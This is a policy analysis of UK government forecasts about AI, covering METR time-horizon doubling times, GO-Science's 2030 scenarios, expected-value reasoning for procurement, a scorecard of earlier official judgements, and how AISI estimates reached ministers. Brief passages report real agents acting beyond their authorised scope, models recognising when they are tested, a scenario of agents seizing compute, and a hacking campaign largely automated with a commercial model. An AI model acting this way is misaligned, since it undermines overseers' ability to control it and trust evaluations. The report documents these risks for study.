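METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and GO-Science's endpoints imply almost exactly 89 days. GO-Science therefore printed a long-run average beside two points from the recent, faster period without explaining the difference.

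The doubling time also depends on the starting date. GO-Science started its comparison at 4 minutes in March 2024, after a year of almost no growth. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 3.6 minutes for a version released that November. Starting from March 2023, the rise to 12 hours would give a doubling time of about 4.6 months.

Errors in the measurements make less difference. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says the uncertainty has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Even if the true horizon was 8 minutes at the start and 6 hours at the end, the doubling time would still be only 4.2 months.

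METR also changed the tasks it uses to measure models in January 2026. The revision lowered its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. A horizon of 12 hours therefore depends heavily on estimated times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

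Both of GO-Science's figures come from METR's tests of mainly software work, so different kinds of task can't explain the gap. But growth does vary between kinds of task, which casts doubt on GO-Science's phrase "across many domains". Its source for the phrase is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compares results from nine existing tests with data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR found doubling times of two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions, and about 20 months for self-driving. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were growing about as fast as those for software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR calls the individual results noisy, and they don't support a common doubling time of seven months.

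The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers have increased that share quickly, but it can't exceed 100%. GO-Science likewise notes that progress may slow if the computing power used to develop AI grows more slowly.

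A planner should use a range of doubling times and check whether the decision changes within it. On all three of METR's trends, models reach month-long software tasks before 2030, so someone planning for 2030 may need to prepare for such models whichever trend is right. But the trend matters a great deal to someone who signed a two-year contract in early 2026, because the models could arrive a year after signing or just after the contract ends. A planner in a department that does little software work should treat all these dates as early, because METR's tasks are neater than most real jobs.

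GO-Science says its scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from METR's data, so the confusion over doubling times doesn't invalidate them, but it does make the boundaries between the trajectories hard to find. GO-Science says models on the slow trajectory complete software tasks that would take a person "days", and models on the middle one complete tasks of "a month or longer". Yet in Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon at 50% success would have reached about 350 hours by the end of that year, or two months of work, which fits the middle trajectory. In 2025, horizons at 80% success were five to seven and a half times shorter than at 50%, and the same ratio would give 47 to 70 hours, which fits "days". The same models could therefore belong to either trajectory, depending on the success rate used.

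### Turning a scenario into forecasts

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, *A Better Crystal Ball*, the foreign policy researcher Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners would first write scenarios, so that they considered futures they might otherwise ignore. They would then identify early signs of each scenario and ask forecasters how likely those signs were. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a whole scenario such as Take-Off, and it would be clear soon enough whether the signs had appeared for the forecasts to be scored.

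GO-Science's scenarios contain plenty of suitable signs. The following invented questions would all close at the end of 2028.

| Question | A "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Are the best downloadable models more than nine months behind the best closed ones? | Transformation Economy |
| Have the share prices of the largest AI companies halved from their peak? | Slow Burn or Open Frontier |
| Have all the main American developers stopped releasing downloadable models? | Take-Off |
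| Have the United States and its closest allies adopted common safety standards for the most capable models? | Augmented Growth |

A single piece of evidence should change how likely an official thinks a scenario is, without settling whether it will happen. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a take-off, and that some sign is three times as likely to appear if a take-off is coming as if it isn't. Her odds start at 1 to 9. If the sign appears, they become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If the sign is only slightly more likely to appear when a take-off is coming, she should hardly change her estimate, however dramatic the sign looks.

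### When a choice depends on the odds

The difference between 10% and 25% might matter, for example, to a department choosing between two ways of buying AI. Option A is a long contract for a service built around models like today's. Option B is a series of short contracts, with enough trained staff to take over if the service fails. The table gives each option's net benefit in invented units, and "slow" means any future without a take-off.

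| | Slow progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −20 |
| Option B | 4 | 2 |

If the chance of a take-off is *p*, the average benefits are:

A: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

B: 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

The two are equal when 28*p* = 6, so A is better on average only if the chance of a take-off is below about 21%. At 10%, A is worth 7 and B is worth 3.8. At 25%, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 3.5.

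In this example, A fails badly in a take-off while B works tolerably in both futures, so the stress test that GO-Science recommends would favour B whether the chance of a take-off was 40% or 1%. An official who always picks the option that survives every scenario is therefore acting as if the chance were above 21%. If the chance is 5%, she gives up 4.6 units on average by choosing B, which is more than B is worth.

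A minister might reasonably accept a lower average outcome to avoid a disaster, because the averages treat a loss of 20 as only twice as important as a gain of 10. But she ought to know that she is making that trade-off.

She also doesn't need a precise number. If the experts' estimates run from 2% to 10%, she can choose A without deciding who is right. If they run from 10% to 40%, she has a good reason to delay, or to pay for a break clause in the long contract. GO-Science could even have helped her without giving percentages, by using one phrase from the Yardstick, because her threshold happens to fall in the gap between "highly unlikely" (up to 20%) and "unlikely" (from 25%).

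### The case for leaving the numbers out

One objection to publishing probabilities is that they can seem more precise than they are. A minister who reads that a take-off has a 12% chance may think somebody measured it, when the figure is the middle of a wide range of opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, for example, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Publishing the range of estimates would deal with most of this objection. It would also show ministers how much informed people disagree, which they cannot learn from the scenarios.

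Another worry is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. GO-Science wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline until 2030, so officials might still be quoting a probability from June 2026 in 2029, after several generations of new models. This is a good argument against putting numbers in a fixed document, but a much weaker one against a separate page of forecasts that someone updates every few months.

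The most serious objection to attaching probabilities is that people would ignore the unlikely futures. GO-Science writes scenarios to be "stretching", so that officials consider possibilities outside their usual assumptions. If it had given the Take-Off scenario an 8% chance, a busy team might have skipped it and tested its plans against only the other four.

A scenario with an 8% chance can still determine which option is better if enough is at stake. If option A lost 100 units in a take-off instead of 20, it would be better on average only if the chance of a take-off were below 5.6%. A department that dismissed an 8% scenario would make the wrong choice because it had misunderstood the number. Officials who understand expected values would not make this mistake, but GO-Science is writing for non-specialists in every department and can't assume they all do.

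As a compromise, each team could stress-test its policy against all five scenarios before looking at the probabilities. The team would have to find out how its plan fails in a take-off before it could dismiss that scenario as too unlikely to matter. The probabilities would then help it decide how much to spend on preventing that failure.

### The health department's three scenarios

GO-Science's report includes one worked example, from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department wanted to find where its current strategies might fail and which actions would work in several futures. It kept GO-Science's framework but treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, because it thought the strategic question for health was how Britain will use, govern and benefit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will exist.

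The department then reinterpreted four of the remaining uncertainties. For instance, it took access to mean whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale and whom it would depend on. It took cooperation to mean, in part, whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department's list does not include displacement, although the department did examine effects on the workforce.

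The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each beyond 2030 to create more extreme conditions. It considered each scenario's effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing. GO-Science describes this process but does not report which strategies failed or what the department changed.

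The department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the only two scenarios in which progress slows. It chose the other three because it considered them the most relevant and because advanced AI would put the most pressure on the system. It did not call the omitted scenarios unlikely. This is a fair way to choose a stress test, since testing a system under severe conditions doesn't require claiming that those conditions are likely.

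The comparison works only if slow progress is always the easier case, and for a health service it might not be. Suppose the department is deciding whether to train fewer doctors because it expects AI to do part of their work. In this invented example, cutting training places is worth 8 if AI becomes highly capable and −15 if progress slows, because hospitals would then be short of doctors. Keeping the places is worth 3 if AI becomes highly capable and 2 if progress slows. Cutting is better on average only if the chance of high capability is above about 77%. A team that looked only at the three high-capability scenarios would compare 8 with 3 each time and recommend the cut. If the department used its exercise to decide this way, it would be assuming, without saying so, that high capability was at least 77% likely.

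There is less evidence for such a judgement in health than in most fields. METR points out that its comparison of domains mostly leaves out the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In Slow Burn, public opposition also deters some uses of AI in health care, so hospitals might not use even the models that work.

The department left out Open Frontier, which scores 2 for security, the lowest of any scenario except Take-Off. In Open Frontier, hostile groups frequently use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, which would include hospitals. The department could have tested its plans against this scenario too, without deciding how likely it was.

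## Which of the government's early judgements about AI have come true?

By late 2026, many of the judgements that British officials made about AI between 2023 and 2025 had reached their deadlines. Most of those clear enough to check were right, but nearly all of the correct ones were predictions that things would carry on much as they were. Officials were less accurate when they expected a change.

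The table covers judgements from the UK government's paper on future risks (Annex A), its assessment of security risks (Annex B), and the NCSC's cyber assessments of January 2024 and May 2025. If officials called an event unlikely and it did not happen, the judgement counts as right.

| Judgement | Source | Likelihood | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models will become more capable | Annex A, October 2023 | Almost certain | Software tasks that AI completes half the time grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours | Right |
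| A few companies will build the frontier models | Annex A, October 2023 | Highly likely | A few American and Chinese firms dominate | Right |
| A few more firms will enter within 18 months | Annex A, October 2023 | Likely | xAI and DeepSeek joined the leaders | Right, on a generous reading |
| Open models will not catch up with the leading laboratories | Annex A, October 2023 | Balance of expert opinion | Open models are still some months behind | Right so far |
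| Demand for high-quality language data will exceed supply by 2026 | Annex A, October 2023 | An outside estimate | A newer estimate is that public text may run out before 2030 | Probably wrong |
| AI progress will slow in the period to 2025 | Annex B, October 2023 | Unlikely | Progress sped up | Right |
| Open models will overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | Annex B, October 2023 | Highly unlikely | Closed models kept their lead | Right |
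| AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | Annex B, October 2023 | Unlikely | AI did 80–90% of one campaign | Right, narrowly |
| Synthetic media will be a large proportion of online content by 2026 | Annex B, October 2023 | "Could" | The government did not define "large" | Too vague |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks by January 2026 | NCSC, January 2024 | Almost certainly | Attackers used AI, but its effect on the totals is unknown | Too vague |
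| Attackers will make "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | NCSC, January 2024 | Unlikely | The NCSC did not define these uses | Too vague |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | NCSC, May 2025 | Unlikely to 2027 | Models have completed simulated attacks in tests | Not yet due |

Much of the evidence about outcomes comes from the June 2026 scenarios report by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which draws on work by METR, Epoch AI and the AI companies. GO-Science also wrote Annex A, so it is sometimes reporting on its own earlier judgements.

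Six of the seven correct judgements in the table predicted that things would continue much as they were. Someone could have got those six right by assuming in October 2023 that models would keep improving, that the same kind of company would stay in front and that nothing dramatic would happen. Only the seventh, that new firms would enter the field, predicted a change.

Some of the predictions that existing trends would continue could have turned out wrong, though. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted thought progress would need new designs to keep up its pace. The judgement that progress was unlikely to slow looked doubtful in spring 2024, because on METR's measure the best models' time horizon had hardly grown between March 2023 and March 2024. It then grew much faster than before.

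### Does three months behind count as behind?

Most of GO-Science's experts thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories, mainly because their developers could not afford enough computing power. Closed models have stayed ahead. GO-Science now estimates that an open model takes around three months to match a closed one. AISI's July 2026 estimate for cyber abilities was four to seven months.

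The difference in ability between two models depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the lag in months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long.

Whether that counts as catching up depends on how much a three-month gap matters. GO-Science says that it still matters in the race between AI companies, but "for societal adoption is almost nothing". It probably matters little to fraudsters either, since they can wait. The 2023 judgement that open models would stay behind was correct, but a minister who read it might have wrongly concluded that the most dangerous abilities would remain with a few companies that could be held to account.

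GO-Science also named Meta as the open-model developer with the resources to compete. Since January 2025 the strongest challenge has come from Chinese companies, which GO-Science did not mention in that discussion.

### Did Amazon and Apple enter the market?

GO-Science judged it likely that a few new firms with large research budgets would enter the frontier market by about April 2025. It said these "could include" Amazon and Apple, but did not predict that either would enter.

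In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the companies at the frontier. Its 2026 account of who dominates frontier development names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, alongside China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. xAI launched its first model within weeks of Annex A, and DeepSeek released the system that made it famous in January 2025. Newcomers did arrive in time, but xAI and DeepSeek were start-ups less than a year old in October 2023, and GO-Science seems to have had large, established companies in mind.

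Amazon is harder to classify. It launched its general-purpose Nova models in December 2024, well before the deadline. The government defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", where "today" could mean when officials wrote the definition or when a new model appears. Amazon probably qualifies by the standard of October 2023 but not by the standard of December 2024. Apple has a weaker claim because it built its models mainly for features on its own devices. A strict grader who required large firms to match the best models of the day could reasonably mark the judgement wrong.

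### Did the language data run out?

The estimate about language data, the only entry marked "wrong" in the table, came from a 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues. GO-Science quoted it without giving a likelihood of its own.

By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was citing a later estimate, that public text written by people may run out before 2030. The verdict is "probably wrong" rather than "wrong" because high-quality text is a smaller category than all public text and could run out sooner. GO-Science says the best models are exhausting the easiest public data to get, but not that a shortage has stopped them improving.

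An error in the estimated supply of usable text must be large to move the date when it runs out by much. GO-Science reports that training datasets have been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, having ten times as much usable text as a researcher had assumed would delay the date by about 2.3 years. A three-year delay would require a twentyfold error, slower dataset growth or a change in the kind of data developers use.

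The kind of data did change, and GO-Science's caveats in 2023 were better than the estimate they accompanied. It pointed out that developers had yet to use vast quantities of non-language data and were exploring synthetic (AI-generated) data. In 2026 it lists both, along with practice environments for reinforcement learning, as ways developers might keep scaling up their models until 2030. It also notes that training models to reason uses less human-generated data.

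### How close did hackers come to full automation?

In Annex B the UK government judged that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking "by 2025". That could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and the annex also referred to "the next 18 months", which would end around April 2025. Later that year Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign that was 80% to 90% automated by AI, according to the Government Office for Science. People did the rest, so the judgement was right on any reading of the deadline.

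The judgement was right only because of the word "fully". If staff time is what limits a hacking group, and AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many campaigns. A company defending itself would care much more about that increase than about whether a person still approved the last few steps. The government could have given a more useful warning by estimating how much of an attack AI could carry out.

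Part of the NCSC's reason for expecting advanced uses of AI to be rare has not held up well. In January 2024 it wrote that training AI on good data would remain crucial to using it effectively in cyber operations to 2025, and that sophisticated uses were highly likely to be limited to attackers who had such data, as well as expertise and money. The spies Anthropic caught may well have had all three, but they used Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, so they did not have to train one. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, because it saw a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would become less important as better models spread.

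The government predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. This is almost certainly true in the weakest sense, that AI led to at least one extra attack, but public incident counts cannot show whether AI noticeably changed the national total.

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". This could still prove correct, but it looks less likely than it did then. Two models have since completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, though the NCSC has not said whether an attack developed in a laboratory would count against its judgement. It wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop", which suggests it was considering what is technically possible as well as what criminals actually do. Before the deadline, the NCSC could still define what would count, while nobody knows which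 definition would favour it.

### Were the 2023 scenarios a good preparation for 2026?

GO-Science did not offer its five 2023 scenarios as predictions, so a fairer test than accuracy is whether an official who had prepared for all five would have been ready for the main features of 2026.

The scenarios include capable AI agents that work by themselves on long tasks, but these appear only in the late 2020s in Unpredictable Advanced AI and as 2030 approaches in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. The best models of early 2026 were less versatile than the systems in those two scenarios, but they could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, so an official who expected to have until 2028 to prepare for useful agents would have been unprepared.

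GO-Science also foresaw that models might recognise tests, but Advanced AI on a Knife Edge linked this problem to a system that its makers call an AGI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, so the problem appeared sooner and in less advanced systems.

In GO-Science's scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pursue their goals at the expense of everything else and take over the data and computing power they need. Real agents have since acted outside the scope their operators authorised. In the scenario, the trouble comes from open-source systems released without much safety infrastructure, but the case AISI investigated in October 2026 involved a closed model from a leading company. All three of the 2023 scenarios in which a few companies control AI score 4 or 5 out of 5 for safety, so an official who relied on these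 scenarios would have been watching open-source developers rather than the leading companies.

Those three scenarios match the concentrated ownership of 2026. But GO-Science gave every scenario either a 1 or a 5 for access, and the real market is somewhere in between. A few companies build the best models, and within months anyone can download something nearly as good. The AI "Wild West" scenario includes advanced models from authoritarian states in 2030. DeepSeek's release came about five years earlier, in January 2025.

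The versions of the scenarios in the UK government's Annex A leave out both reasoning models and the people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, some of whom have come to serious harm.

In the AI Disappoints scenario, investors lose interest, but capital spending by the largest technology firms actually more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The scenario was fairly close on business use, which was patchy in 2026 despite rapid technical progress. According to the Government Office for Science, only about one in four British firms used AI that year, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

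It is too soon to conclude that GO-Science was generally too cautious about timing. A check in 2026 can show that something happened earlier than in a scenario, but not whether an event set in 2029 will happen late. Five detailed stories are also bound to contain something that resembles almost any future, so a match is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem.

### How much can a scorecard prove?

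The table has too few judgements to show whether officials were well calibrated or seriously underconfident. Only six have both a Yardstick phrase and a verdict of right or wrong, and all six were right. Taking the middle of each band, officials put the chances of the outcomes that occurred at 97.5%, 85%, 65%, 70%, 85% and 70%. If those chances were correct and the outcomes were independent, all six judgements would be right about 22% of the time. If officials had been far too cautious and the true chance was 95% in every case, all six would be right about 74% of the time.

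The verdict on the judgement about new firms is also disputed. If a strict grader marked it as wrong, the total would be five out of six, close to the 4.7 that perfectly calibrated officials would get right on average. The outcomes are not really independent either, because most depended on a few companies continuing to make rapid progress.

The score also depends on which judgements someone chooses to check, and anyone choosing now already knows what happened. For example, GO-Science judged in Annex A that academics were highly likely to continue to have less access to computing resources than industry. Adding several judgements like that would raise the score without showing more skill at forecasting. Limiting the table to questions on which well-informed people disagreed in 2023 would leave perhaps three or four.

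Vague judgements often look more accurate in hindsight. The government said that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" emerge, which could hardly have been wrong, because any list of risks will leave some out. A sympathetic reader could now count the harm linked to emotional reliance on chatbots as one of these risks, since Annex B does not mention it.

A scorecard also leaves out questions that officials failed to consider, such as whether a Chinese company would lead in open models by 2025, or whether models would improve by taking longer over each answer. Both developments affected ministers' options more than some of the events that officials judged correctly.

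## Did these judgements change what ministers said and did?

Ministers can ignore an accurate forecast, or make a decision that fits a forecast for other reasons. A judgement therefore counts here as having influenced ministers only if a minister or an official document cited it or repeated its wording or figures, or if someone who took part in a decision testified that the judgement made a difference. It isn't enough that a minister acted soon after officials reached the judgement.

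A judgement can pass this test and still have affected only what ministers said, because they also look for figures to support decisions they have already made. The best evidence of influence comes from 2026, when ministers repeated AISI's estimate of how fast AI was improving and the Prime Minister quoted AISI's warning about losing control. In 2023 Rishi Sunak cited the papers his officials had written for the Bletchley summit, but he had decided to hold the summit months before the papers came out.

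### A summit planned before the papers

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's joint statement with the companies, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The statement does not record who raised existential threats or how likely anyone thought they were. The executives also agreed to work with the taskforce, which already had £100 million and later became AISI. At the time, GO-Science was still consulting experts for its paper on future risks, and Sunak did not publish its view of existential risk until five months after the meeting.

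In early June Matt Clifford, a technology investor helping Sunak set up the taskforce, gave an interview to TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported him as saying that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". According to The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023), policymakers also had two years left to bring AI under control. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that Clifford put AI overtaking human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", among the fastest forecasts.

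The press had applied the same period to three different events: deadly weapons, the last chance to regulate, and superhuman AI. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* notes that Clifford later said the headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views. The National reported that his original remarks came hours before Sunak flew to Washington, where he was expected to argue for international co-operation on AI. The timing was only a coincidence, and Sunak could have learned his adviser's views without a television interview.

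Clifford gave much better evidence on 8 November, when he told MPs why Sunak had called the summit. He said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment. He added that nobody, including the companies, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. In the summer, during what Clifford called "the calm before the storm", Sunak had decided to hold the summit.

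Here a participant testifies that a forecast affected the date of a summit, but the forecast doesn't seem to have come from the government's papers. The discussion paper for the summit assumed that spending on training would triple every year, so it would be nine times as high after two years. Clifford's range starts at about that level and ends more than ten times higher. He may have got the range from the companies or from his own work as an investor.

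### What Sunak took from the papers

Sunak (2023) cited the papers in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which he gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence community, and called the papers "a stark warning". The table compares his wording with the papers'.

| Risk | The papers | Sunak |
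|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Generative AI "can be used" to assemble the knowledge; no likelihood given | AI "could make it easier" to build them |
| Crime | AI is highly likely to make fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent | Criminals "could exploit AI" |
| Loss of control | Many experts think it very unlikely; many others see "a real possibility" | A risk in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" |

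In his speech, Sunak used "could" for both AI-assisted crime and terrorists' biological weapons, so his audience could not tell that the government was more confident about crime than about any other risk. Analysts had put the chance of more AI-assisted crime at 80% to 90% and had given no figure for weapons.

Sunak was clearer about loss of control, but he simplified the experts' disagreement. In the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), GO-Science had written that many experts saw an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely". Sunak called the risk "uncertain and unlikely" as his own view, and said people did not need to lose sleep over it. He also linked loss of control to "super intelligence", whereas GO-Science had stressed that a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. He did not mention the report's five scenarios for 2030.

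Sunak's reasons for acting came largely from outside the government. He argued that even an unlikely risk deserved attention because the consequences would be so serious, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of it. The only document he quoted on the risk was the public statement on extinction, signed by hundreds of AI experts. He could have learned of it from officials, who had cited it in the discussion paper, but it had also been front-page news in May.

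In the same speech he announced that Britain would set up the AI Safety Institute. He said that only the developers were testing their models, that they had incentives to build the best models fastest, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. None of these reasons depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In its founding document, DSIT said it wanted to avoid Britain and the world being "caught off guard" in a field that was "highly uncertain". Ministers were in effect funding tests because they did not trust anyone's forecast, and GO-Science's paper would have supported that decision. But the taskforce already existed, and TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) credits Clifford with a key part in turning it into the Institute.

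Sunak also used uncertainty as an argument against legislation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A minister who wanted a law could have used the same uncertainty to argue that waiting for proof was too dangerous.

### The Bletchley Declaration

All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford told MPs that it was the first shared statement on what frontier AI is and its risks. He said it covered catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, as well as harms to society. The government had published its papers to inform the summit's discussions, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), and they deal with both kinds of harm.

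This makes it plausible that the papers influenced the declaration. But both kinds of harm were widely discussed in AI circles in 2023, and Clifford did not credit the papers with any of the wording in his account of the negotiations. He said the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to include China. Twenty-eight governments can agree much more easily that a risk is serious than that it has a 15% chance of happening, so negotiators had little use for probabilities.

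The summit probably contributed more to later forecasts than it gained from earlier ones. It led to the International AI Safety Report. Nine leading developers and a group of governments also agreed that national security bodies would help test the next generation of models before release. AISI needed that kind of access to measure how fast the models were improving.

### Ministers without dates

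The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but its first big AI document was about growth. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from Clifford and announced it in DSIT's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) on 13 January 2025. Kyle called for "decisive action before it is too late", which implies a deadline but doesn't specify one. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025) confirms that Clifford became Keir Starmer's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser the same month. He left at the end of July, having been able to give his views on the pace of AI directly to two prime ministers of different parties.

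Kyle did use one formal assessment of AI's future, the first International AI Safety Report, which he sent to MPs on 29 January (Kyle, 2025). In a letter about the AI Security Institute, he cited it as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He was partly justifying the Institute's work with a report its own staff had helped to produce, though independent scientists controlled the content. He was blunter at the Munich Security Conference, where he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. That remark describes how bad the outcome would be and doesn't indicate how likely he thought it was.

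The Institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" that February. If ministers had changed it because they thought loss of control had become less likely, Kyle would have had no reason to raise the subject in his letter. Britain may have wanted to please the new American administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, but that explanation rests mainly on timing, so it fails the same test.

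Ministers were reluctant to say when AGI might arrive. Kyle told PoliticsHome that he had sat with the people creating frontier models and none could tell him what their technology would be able to do in three months' time. This seems to conflict with GO-Science's view in 2023 that companies may have a fair idea of what their next models will do. The executives may have been cautious with a minister who could regulate them, or they may have known roughly how good the next model would be but not which skills it would have.

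In November 2025, in a written answer in the Lords about the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That wording is consistent with believing that the chance of AGI by 2030 was 2%, or 60%. She deferred to AISI on the question, saying its role was to build the evidence.

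In a Lords debate early in 2026, a peer rather than a minister gave dates for AGI. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports him saying that most experts expect it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. The surveys GO-Science had cited in 2023 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for an even chance of human-level AI. His range covers only the early part of theirs, so he probably got it from another source.

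Starmer took an adviser, Jade Leung, from AISI. By December 2025 she was both the Prime Minister's AI Adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Imperial Policy Forum's *Prime Minister’s AI Advisor and Parliamentary Secretary for the Cabinet Office* calls her "recently appointed" but does not give the date. She could tell the Prime Minister about AISI's estimates months before the public saw them. She therefore had an opportunity to influence him, but her appointment isn't evidence that she changed his mind. If she did persuade him that AI was speeding up, outsiders could not tell whether AISI's measurements or her own opinions had convinced him.

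### The four-month figure

On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and the security minister Dan Jarvis sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI assessed frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Kendall repeated both figures two weeks later in a speech at RUSI, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026).

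| Date | Who gave it | Doubling time | What was doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | Length of cyber tasks |
| February 2026 | AISI, internally | 4.7 months | Length of cyber tasks, at 80% success |
| 15 April 2026 | Kendall and Jarvis | 4 months | "Frontier model capabilities" |
| 28 April 2026 | Kendall | 4 months | "AI model capabilities" |
| May 2026 | AISI, using METR's results | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview | Length of software tasks, at 80% success |

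The ministers named AISI as their source, so its work clearly influenced the letter. But AISI's published estimate for cyber tasks rounds to five months, not four. The ministers may have used a figure for software tasks, like the one AISI published in May. Or AISI may have given them a new estimate for cyber tasks that included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it had just tested, though its May post did not include such an estimate.

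The ministers also said that "capabilities" were doubling, but AISI measures the length of task that models can complete in a narrow set of cyber tests. Capabilities have no unit, so they can't literally double. A company director who read the letter might have concluded that hackers would become twice as dangerous every four months, which AISI's tests on undefended systems can't show. The letter was at least about cyber attacks, but in her speech Kendall applied the figure to AI in general.

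She then used it to forecast that, if the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what would take software engineers weeks. AISI has warned against reading its trends as forecasts.

Kendall's conclusion depends less on the four-month doubling time than it seems. In METR's results, the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks in February 2026, at 50% success. Over the 22 months to the end of 2027, that would grow to about 540 hours, or 14 working weeks, if it doubled every four months, and to 81 hours, or two working weeks, if it doubled every eight. The doubling time matters more for reliable work, and Kendall did not specify a success rate. In 2025, horizons at 80% success were five to seven and a half times shorter than at 50%. If that was still true in February 2026, the starting point would be about two hours, which would grow to two or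 three working weeks at the faster rate and no more than two working days at the slower one.

The part of her forecast about AI finishing the work "in hours" doesn't follow from the trend, because a time horizon is based on how long the task takes a person. AI models often work faster than people, but a forecast of their speed would need separate evidence.

The figure does not seem to have changed the government's advice. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They said the government recommended the same measures against traditional threats. These measures made sense whether capabilities were doubling every four months or every eight, so the figure mainly served to persuade directors to act quickly.

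AISI's 4.7-month estimate was not the only thing that prompted the letter. AISI had reached it in February, but the ministers wrote about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, and they mentioned that OpenAI had expanded access to its own cyber tools the night before. The Record reported that the governor of the Bank of England had also warned of systemic cyber risks, while the security expert Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat. AISI's tests of Mythos gave ministers an independent reason to take Anthropic's announcement seriously. Without those tests, they might still have written, but they would have had to rely on the company's word.

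### A warning quoted by the Prime Minister

The clearest example of influence came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he attributed his main warning to AISI. He quoted an AISI letter almost word for word: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

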